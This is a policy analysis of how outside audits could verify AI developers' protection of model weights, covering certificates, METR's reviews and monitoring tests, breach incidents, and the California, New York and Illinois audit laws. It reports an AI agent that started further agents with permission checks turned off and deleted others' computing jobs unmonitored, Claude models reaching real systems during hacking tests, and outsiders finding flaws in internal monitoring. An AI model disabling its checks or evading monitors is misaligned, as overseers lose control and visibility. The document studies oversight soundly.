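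OpenAI's framework has the most promising provision for auditing. It calls for outside auditors to validate the company's security controls regularly, both for compliance with standards and for robustness against identified threats. Validating robustness would be an independent check of resistance to those threats, but its value would depend on which threats OpenAI had identified and whether anyone outside the company saw the result.

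### Certificates and their scope

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all advertise SOC 2 reports, and the first three also hold ISO 27001 certificates. These reports and certificates provide little information about how well the companies protect model weights from theft, because the companies describe the scope of the audits in terms of products.

| Company | What it advertises | Scope as described to customers |
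|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Its commercial services; customers can request the reports |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 | Its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT |
| Google | SOC 2, ISO 27001 | Google Cloud, including the platform through which it rents out its models |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type II | Its services for business customers |

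Meta has had less reason to seek a certificate for its models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines sends Meta no data to protect.

None of these descriptions makes clear whether the research clusters that train and store unreleased models are in scope. An audit of a customer-facing service should include some review of how the released weights it runs are protected, but a copy of those weights usually stays on the research systems after launch, and the audit may not cover those systems.

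Anthropic's February report connects the certificates only loosely to weight security. The company says it has "attempted to broadly align" its program with SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and to extend these standards to cover risks to weights. This description of its own approach is much weaker evidence than an auditor's opinion on the controls around the weights.

The inventory of models in the same report shows that a full audit would have to cover several companies' systems. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the model runs on all of their systems. If, for illustration, there were four such environments, each with an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be nearly 8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078). An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own service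 would have covered a quarter of that risk.

Government approval of one copy of a model does not protect the other copies. Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security agencies run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and their users need security clearances and must work from accredited networks. At the time of the report, the most capable of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public, so a spy who wanted that model would have had little reason to attack the copy on the government's secret network.

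### What outsiders have examined

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest outside comparison. A panel of seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
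| xAI | F | D |

Readers can learn little from these grades about how hard it would be to steal a model. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about protecting weights, though the four on safety frameworks include how a company treats the risks it has identified. The panel also relied on public documents and a questionnaire that four of the five companies answered (xAI did not), so it graded self-attestations without testing them.

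In its index, the Future of Life Institute finds that the frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". It credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, and urges Google DeepMind to adopt an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing mechanisms. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Those pledges are separate from security, but the changes show that a company can rewrite its framework.

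Governments have tested models directly, usually to find out what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within a day of the report. But the testers were attacking a product that any customer could use, and nobody has published a comparable test in which a government team tried to reach a developer's weights.

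### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had closer access to the companies than most outsiders. Its main concern is misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They base this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

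METR had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The blogger explains that Anthropic withheld certain weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives readers of the public version too favorable a picture, which only a reviewer with access to the internal version can correct.

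METR discussed Anthropic's monitoring of what AI models do inside the company, but did not review its defenses against theft by foreign states. Anthropic has other systems for catching outside hackers and malicious employees, and those may be better or worse. Still, this one case is a reason for caution about developers' descriptions of their own security, because independent reviewers thought less of the safeguards when they saw the unpublished details.

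The terms of the review were also restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could not inspect the systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. But if a company with such a veto blocked a review, the public would probably never hear of it.

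Anthropic has since agreed to broader access for a different purpose. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models undergoing hacking tests got into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the cause was a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which let the models reach the internet. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently over an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. An auditor of weight security would want the same terms, especially the interviews, because an engineer may know about an undocumented copy of the weights.

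METR has also tested developers' monitoring systems. Early in 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has patched. In October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that a similar pilot exercise at OpenAI had also found several. Two exercises are too few to establish a pattern, but in both, outsiders quickly found vulnerabilities that the company had missed.

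The method could be adapted to assess the security of model weights. METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing a single model at its release. Its reasons concern misalignment, but they apply at least as well to theft, because a thief attacks the company's systems, which change constantly between product launches.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. This is weaker than assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, but the managers under review no longer make the final decision.

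### The intrusion at OpenAI and access to Mythos Preview

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but decided not to announce the breach publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when The New York Times reported the breach.

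According to the Times's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and so did not steal the weights. OpenAI's reason for staying silent matters because companies are used to disclosing breaches that harm their customers, but stolen research or weights might harm the public without affecting any customer's data. For more than a year, anyone who judged OpenAI's security by its public record would have missed this breach.

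Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the intrusion that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him over what it called a leak, and rejected his account of its security. Aschenbrenner was in a dispute with the company, which had a reputation to protect, and no independent examiner has published findings that would show who was right.

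In the second incident, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic says it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, and that the contractors did not reach any model weights or customer data.

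The ninety-minute response was fast, but the contractors had access for roughly two weeks, so the weak point was detection. The incident doesn't contradict Anthropic's ASL-3 claim, which covers theft of model weights, not unauthorized use of a model. But it shows that people with far fewer resources than a state got around a restriction on one of the company's most sensitive models. They went through a supplier's environment, which a SOC 2 report on Anthropic's own services could easily have left out.

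Anthropic's suppliers were also involved in a longer lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

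Those filters don't protect weights, but a switched-off safeguard around the weights could go unnoticed in the same way. The filters were also one of the main protections Anthropic announced under ASL-3 in May 2025, so its public account of that half of the standard was incomplete from the first month, and apparently neither the public nor Anthropic knew. An auditor who asked for a record of the contractors' flagged conversations might have noticed that there were none and caught the fault.

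### What no outsider has verified

No independent examiner has published a finding that any of the five developers can keep its model weights from a criminal syndicate, let alone from a state. Anthropic and xAI claim to stop most non-state attackers, but the only public support for this is their own assessments. Private tests may well support the claim. Anthropic planned to hire outside red teams and OpenAI's framework calls for outside auditors, but a regulator or customer who hasn't seen the results can't rely on them much.

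More basic facts are also unconfirmed. The developers have not published any outside check of how many copies of their weights exist, where those copies are, or how many people can access them. No outsider has publicly confirmed that the limits on outgoing data cover every connection. No one has independently searched a developer's networks for signs of an old theft and reported the results, so the lack of any known theft by a state depends on what each company has noticed and chosen to disclose.

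One incident in Anthropic's August report suggests how much a company might fail to notice. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the additional agents. One agent deleted many of other people's computing jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents because the jobs were missing. An agent or intruder that copied files instead would not have left this sign. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check.

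False statements about security may soon become more expensive for AI developers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. If the sale goes ahead, investors could sue over misleading claims about the company's security, as SolarWinds's shareholders did.

Some of the missing facts would be easy to verify. Anthropic, for example, defines sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. An outside examiner could count them in a few days and publish the total without helping an attacker much. Readers could then compare the total with RAND's limits for SL3.

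## How mandatory audits fell out of the California and New York laws

California legislators have twice tried to make AI developers hire outside auditors. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which included an audit requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 they added a weaker requirement to its successor, SB 53, but took it out before Newsom signed the bill. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also had an audit clause, but the law does not.

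| Text | Audit requirement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | None; a state office would accredit auditors for developers that wanted one | A committee made audits compulsory |
| SB 1047, committee amendments, June 2024 | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model | Later amendments replaced the certificate with a yearly audit |
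| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | From 2026, a yearly audit of compliance with the bill's safety and security duties | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | None | A committee added one |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | From 2030, a yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol | Legislators removed it |
| SB 53, September 2025 | None | Newsom signed the bill |

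### The attackers that SB 1047 named

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to set up reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required these protections to suit the risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

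Unlike SOC 2 and FedRAMP, SB 1047 specified an attacker. It defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine hacking, physical entry and deception to get into an organization's systems and stay there. The Pentagon uses the same term for the intruders that Level 3 of its contractor program is meant to stop. SB 1047's definition doesn't mention governments, but it fits RAND's state-level categories, OC4 and OC5, well.

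The duty required only reasonable and appropriate protections, so a developer would not automatically have broken the law if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights. Because SL5 was not yet achievable, a court might well have decided that a reasonable developer did not have to stop the most capable states.

The bill also required each developer to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Google DeepMind's promise about SL2 was probably too loosely worded to meet that requirement.

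### How audits became compulsory

At first, SB 1047 relied more on developers' own word. Before training a model, a developer could certify that the model would have no hazardous capabilities and so escape most of the bill's other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could know this about a model that did not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, agreed that the arrangement was confusing and proposed abolishing it.

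The same amendments made audits compulsory. The earlier text had required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. From January 2028, the committee's version would have required a developer to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model.

The bill would have required companies to get a certificate from a state-approved auditor before release. The committee insisted that this did not create a licensing regime, but such a certificate is close to a license, except that a private firm decides whether to grant it. The requirement would also have put auditors under great pressure, because refusing to sign could have held up a product worth billions of dollars to the client paying their fee.

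By late August the requirement was earlier but weaker. Developers would have needed a yearly audit from January 2026, two years sooner, but they no longer needed a certificate to release a model. The auditor was to see unredacted materials and write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority
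- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer had to publish the report, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or other legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

The audit covered every duty in the same section of the bill, including the one on security. An auditor would therefore have had to decide whether a developer's protections were reasonable against advanced persistent threats, which depends on how well they would resist an attack. A cautious auditor might instead have listed the protections and compared them with those of other developers. The bill encouraged this somewhat by making such comparisons relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. If every developer's security was inadequate against a state, each could still have looked reasonable by comparison.

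The audit requirement was also due to begin a year before the state's January 2027 deadline for issuing binding rules for auditors. The first auditors might have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, for a kind of audit that hardly anyone had done.

### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August to answer industry critics. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and so presents them favorably.

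The bill had required developers to certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Opponents had warned that developers could go to jail over misuse of their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. Among other changes, the amendments removed the perjury penalty and renamed the certification a "statement of compliance". An officer who lied in it would have been liable only under the existing law on giving false documents to a public agency.

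The self-attestation was still demanding. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it and explain how they had checked, including what they had read and which outsiders they had relied on. They also had to assess the risk that following the company's protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of certain kinds of damage, or something comparably grave. Pentagon suppliers never have to say whether meeting all their requirements would be enough.

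Another amendment limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer with a damning audit report but no known theft would have risked bad publicity and perhaps a court order, but not a fine. If a violation led to a theft, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing power.

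Calvin explains that the state's previously optional guidance for auditors would become binding, and that the Attorney General could seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important. The developer would still have hired its own auditor. Officials might have restricted this, since the new rules were supposed to ensure auditors' independence, but the bill did not require them to.

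The August amendments weakened the company's signed statement but kept the audit requirement. Both houses passed the bill at the end of that month with that requirement still in it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so neither the audit duty nor anything else in the bill became law, including the security duty and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

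Newsom does not mention audits in the long passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee later reproduced. His main objection is that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. He warns of a "false sense of security", a phrase that critics of audits also use, but he uses it about the bill's focus on large models.

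Newsom may have disliked the audits too, but nothing in those passages supports the claim that the audits caused the veto. He then appointed a group of experts to advise on a new law, and the group supported outside assessment, which is weak evidence against that claim.

### The expert group and SB 53's audit clause

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which reported in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, quotes the group's argument at length. The group wrote that transparency is valuable but limited by what developers know, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. It called third-party risk assessment "essential".

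The group gave three reasons for preferring outsiders. Thousands of people are willing to evaluate models, far more than any company employs. Outsiders come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice different problems. They also have no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer.

That last reason doesn't fit a compulsory audit well. The group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom a developer hires to evaluate its models. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays looks more like one of these contractors. The group was also thinking mainly of people who test what models can do. Thousands of outsiders can attempt that, but very few people could usefully inspect the servers that hold the weights. The group's report supports independent checking in general, but it supports this kind of audit less clearly than the committee suggested.

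SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the committee, which compared this with letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add one. From January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report on two things:

1. whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol
2. any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell

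This audit was much narrower than the one in SB 1047. SB 53 required a developer to describe how it secured the weights, but did not require it to protect them. The auditor would have checked whether the description was true. Because developers would have chosen their own commitments, a company that promised little could have passed easily, as with a SOC 2 report.

The clause would probably also have produced audit teams poorly suited to checking security. It required each team to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of AI models, but not a specialist in computer security. A team without one might not have known where to look for a stray copy of the weights.

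The second item required the auditor to list every unclear passage. This could have embarrassed developers into writing something that could be checked, even though the SolarWinds ruling had given companies a reason to be vague. But few people would have read the list, because the auditor was to send the Attorney General only a high-level summary, and the public would have seen only an anonymized version of that summary.

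### The removal of the clause

The committee approved the bill 10–0 in July. Legislators dropped the audit clause about six weeks later. Transformer reported in early September that they had removed it the previous week, and the change appeared in the printed bill of September 5.

In its analysis for a second hearing on September 11, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It listed thirteen changes, starting with the removal of the audits. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The summary prepared for the full chamber, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of the audits but gives no reason.

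The record shows that legislators cut the audits to satisfy opponents, but not which opponents asked for the cut or what they said. The letters the committee printed don't settle this. The July letters responded to a version of the bill that did not yet require audits, and the September letter responded to one that no longer did. In the printed excerpts, neither the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, nor the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argues against audits. They may have done so in private, since Transformer reported that the industry was making most of its complaints about SB 53 in Wiener's office.

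### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through committees. In July the California committee wrote that the act required large developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance, and called this arguably the most important difference between the two bills. It cited the New York requirement to argue for adding one to SB 53.

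The committee may have been reading an out-of-date text. Its footnote links to version "A" of the New York bill, and New York adds a new letter each time a bill is amended, so the version that passed could have been a later one without the clause. The committee's September comparison of the two bills gives this some support. SB 53 had lost its audits by then, so the bills should have differed again if New York's still had the clause, but the committee did not mention a difference.

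If the audit clause was still in the bill that passed, it must have been removed afterward, while the act awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. New York's law now resembles California's, and New York may have dropped audits because California had, but not if the clause was already gone by June. The California documents don't explain New York's decision, so it is only a guess that the objections raised in California also persuaded legislators in Albany.

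### The case against compulsory audits

The fullest objections come from the debate over a different bill, AB 1405, which the same Assembly committee considered in April 2025. It would have required auditors of AI systems to register with the state, without requiring anyone to hire one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources to do the work. It also cited the cost. The committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), sets out these concerns and the committee's replies.

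The complaint about standards was largely right in 2025, at least for model weights, because RAND's lists were not meant as a compliance standard and the SL5 standard did not exist yet. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write rules for auditors, which was a reasonable solution, but the rules were due too late for the first audits. The SB 53 clause avoided the problem by having auditors check each developer against its own protocol. Those audits would not have had to wait for someone to write a standard, but they would have been much less informative.

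There was also a shortage of auditors. Commenters on the expert group's draft report described an "immature third-party evaluation ecosystem" and said that evaluators struggled to get access to the systems they were supposed to examine. The committee replied that firms appear once there is work for them. After New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of software used in hiring, several companies began to offer them. These companies check software for bias and could do little to assess defenses against a foreign intelligence service, but the example shows that a legal requirement can create a market.

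SB 53's sponsors tried to give a market for audits time to develop by delaying the requirement until 2030. The committee called the delay a "four-year runway" and argued that government should help build a market that serves the public when private demand will not. The Pentagon's contractor program partly tested this idea. Dozens of assessment firms signed up before outside assessments were due to become mandatory, but they got little work, and the Pentagon then suspended the requirement. An accounting firm deciding whether to train AI security auditors for 2030 would have had good reason to wait and see whether California kept its requirement.

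AB 1405 responded to concerns about auditors' conduct. It would have barred registered auditors from holding a financial interest in a client beyond what the audit required, and from taking a job with the client for twelve months afterward. It would also have required them to publish a description of their procedures. These rules were sensible, but they did not address the problem found in the Gujarat trial, because the client would still have chosen and paid the auditor.

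Cost is the weakest objection to auditing frontier developers. An AI developer's audit would surely cost more than the $102,000 estimated for a small Pentagon supplier's, but even at a hundred times that amount, it would take only about 2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 now classes as large. At the original revenue threshold of $100 million, it would have taken 10 percent, a serious burden. Legislators raised the threshold in the same set of amendments that removed the audits, so they dropped the requirement even though the higher threshold addressed the objection about cost.

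The worry about secrets is more serious. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that SB 53 would make developers publish details of how they protect their weights, and compared this to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. That is a fair objection to publication, but it counts in favor of audits, because a developer can show an auditor what it could never publish. SB 1047 gave auditors unredacted access for this purpose. Calvin adds that auditors would have helped ensure that companies did not redact too much. The auditors' files would also have needed protection, since they would be useful to a thief.

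A last objection is that audits become paperwork. In September the coalition complained that SB 53 could fine a company $1 million for a paperwork error, though it was referring to developers' reports, not auditors'. The objection is stronger against the audit clause, because developers might have cited clean audit reports on their paperwork as proof that their weights were safe.

Some of the supporters' arguments were also weak. The committee cited a KPMG survey in which 91 percent of business leaders believed regular audits were the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. The survey shows that audits are popular but doesn't show that they work, and KPMG has a commercial interest because it sells them. The committee also suggested that independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis if energy companies had faced them earlier. Audits might have done so if the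 auditors had seen the companies' internal research on warming, but an auditor who only checked whether an oil company had followed its own written procedures would not have needed to read that research.

On balance, the objections were better reasons to delay and improve the audit clause than to drop it. The argument about immaturity also grows weaker with time. OpenAI has since come out in favor of outside audits, and Illinois passed a law requiring them in 2026. But the public would have learned little from the clause California dropped about whether a developer could resist a nation-state attack. SB 1047's version was the greater loss because it included a security duty and a published report.

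### What SB 53 relies on instead

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against theft by insiders or outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess risks. The committee notes that the bill sets no particular standard for any of these practices. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it uses no third parties to assess risks.

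A developer must follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still lower its standard, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but if the change is material, it must now publish the new version within 30 days and justify it. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Transformer points out that judges and juries could also use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

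The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A late amendment exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption protects an executive who honestly repeats what the security team reported, and without an auditor the executive is less likely to hear a different account. The maximum penalty for a single false statement is less than a quarter of what the defense contractor MORSECORP paid over its inflated security score.

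Someone has to discover the false statement first, most likely an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who secures the model weights would probably qualify, but a technician who noticed a stray copy might not. The July version had also covered contractors. After legislators removed them, the committee pointed out that the bill would not protect outside red-teamers and auditors, although they are among the outsiders most likely to see how a developer's security works.

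Transformer concluded that without audits the bill was more "trust" than "verify", and that catching a developer would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, was more favorable. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Cuéllar, a co-author, co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic.

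The description fits the law's aim better than its contents. The provisions the committee lists let the state receive documents and let the Attorney General sue, but none lets the state inspect a developer's systems. The Office of Emergency Services, which handles the reports, expected the work to cost perhaps a few million dollars a year, according to the California Legislature's summary. FedRAMP has a larger budget and still struggled to review one Microsoft product. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

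They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights within 15 days. Under the September version, developers must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that finds a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model does not have to tell California if it knows of nobody the copy has hurt.

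## The Illinois audit law, the federal plans and the EU code

Illinois, unlike California and New York, has made outside audits compulsory for the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audits begin in 2028, unless Congress replaces them with federal ones first. In the meantime, six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House, and developers can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice.

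### Who must be audited, and when

The Illinois act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It requires an audit only for a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company is covered. California uses the same two thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

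From January 1, 2027, each large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. From January 1, 2028, it must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't specify the period an audit must cover. If a developer hired an auditor in January 2028 and the work took nine months, the public might see nothing until November. A SOC 2 Type II report must state the period it covers, so a reader knows whether the auditor looked at three months or twelve.

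### What the auditor must do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, the risk summaries they send to the state, and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. Several law firms describe the audit as covering the whole act, which is broader than the text requires.

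The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", list any material deviations with the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The act doesn't define "substantially". Suppose a developer's framework promises that a second employee will approve every access to the weights, but the developer enforces this on only nine of its ten clusters. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had substantially complied, even though a thief could steal the weights through the tenth cluster alone. The auditor could list that cluster as a deviation or leave it out as immaterial.

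A developer may not hire an auditor if either company "has a financial interest in the other party". The audit fee doesn't count, because the act expressly allows it, but the fee may not depend on the results, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still hire a more lenient firm the next year, the same pressure that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The act also doesn't require rotation or limit the other work an auditor can sell to the same client. Illinois will already be collecting a levy from developers, but it will spend the money on its own officials, and each developer will pay its auditor directly.

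The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the term "generally accepted auditing standards" for their rules on auditing financial statements, which don't explain how to judge the protection of model weights. The act names no other standard and, unlike SB 1047, does not require a state agency to write one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI systems as an open technical and policy challenge, so two competent auditors could do very different work and both comply.

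Auditors also need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Few firms will qualify at first, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), because accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. The law firm suggests that companies with SOC 2 experience could learn the rest by 2028. They would at least know how to test access controls. The act doesn't require anyone on the audit team to know about computer security, a gap it shares with the clause that California dropped.

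MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to build that expertise. But Congress may override the requirement before it takes effect, much as the Pentagon suspended its contractor assessments, so an audit firm would be taking a risk by hiring now.

The auditor's right of access may be the weakest part of the act. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to computer systems. An auditor could argue that logs and server lists are materials, but would find it harder to insist on searching the network for a stray copy of the weights like the one in RAND's example.

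### Who sees the report

Only the developer and its auditor are sure to see the full report. The developer must keep a copy for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

Those two offices can request the report, but the act gives them only a copy "with redactions". The law firm Cooley tells clients that they must provide the audit report to the state, but doesn't mention the redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have requested an unredacted copy.

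Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Almost any detailed finding about how a company protects its weights could be redacted on these grounds. Readers might therefore learn that a developer had substantially complied and that findings about its security had been redacted, but not what those findings were.

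### What a clean audit would mean for the weights

A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The act doesn't define "unreleased", though the word presumably covers a model that customers can use but not download. The act also doesn't set a level of security or say which attackers the practices should stop. An auditor would therefore check that the framework describes some practices and that the developer follows them. Whether those practices are meant to stop a foreign intelligence service depends on what the developer wrote in the framework.

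Three invented developers show how this could work out.

| What the framework promises | What the developer does | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reviews of who can reach the weights | Holds all four reviews | Substantially complied |
| Protection against most non-state attackers | Installs every control it listed for that purpose | Substantially complied, if the auditor accepts the developer's view that the controls are enough |
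| Protection against most state operations, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Installs everything except the hardware limit | Material deviation |

The third developer probably has the best security but gets the worst report. It could avoid a bad report by promising less, since Illinois, like California, lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. A developer that cares about its reputation might not want to explain such a change in public, but the legally safest course would be to promise only what it already does.

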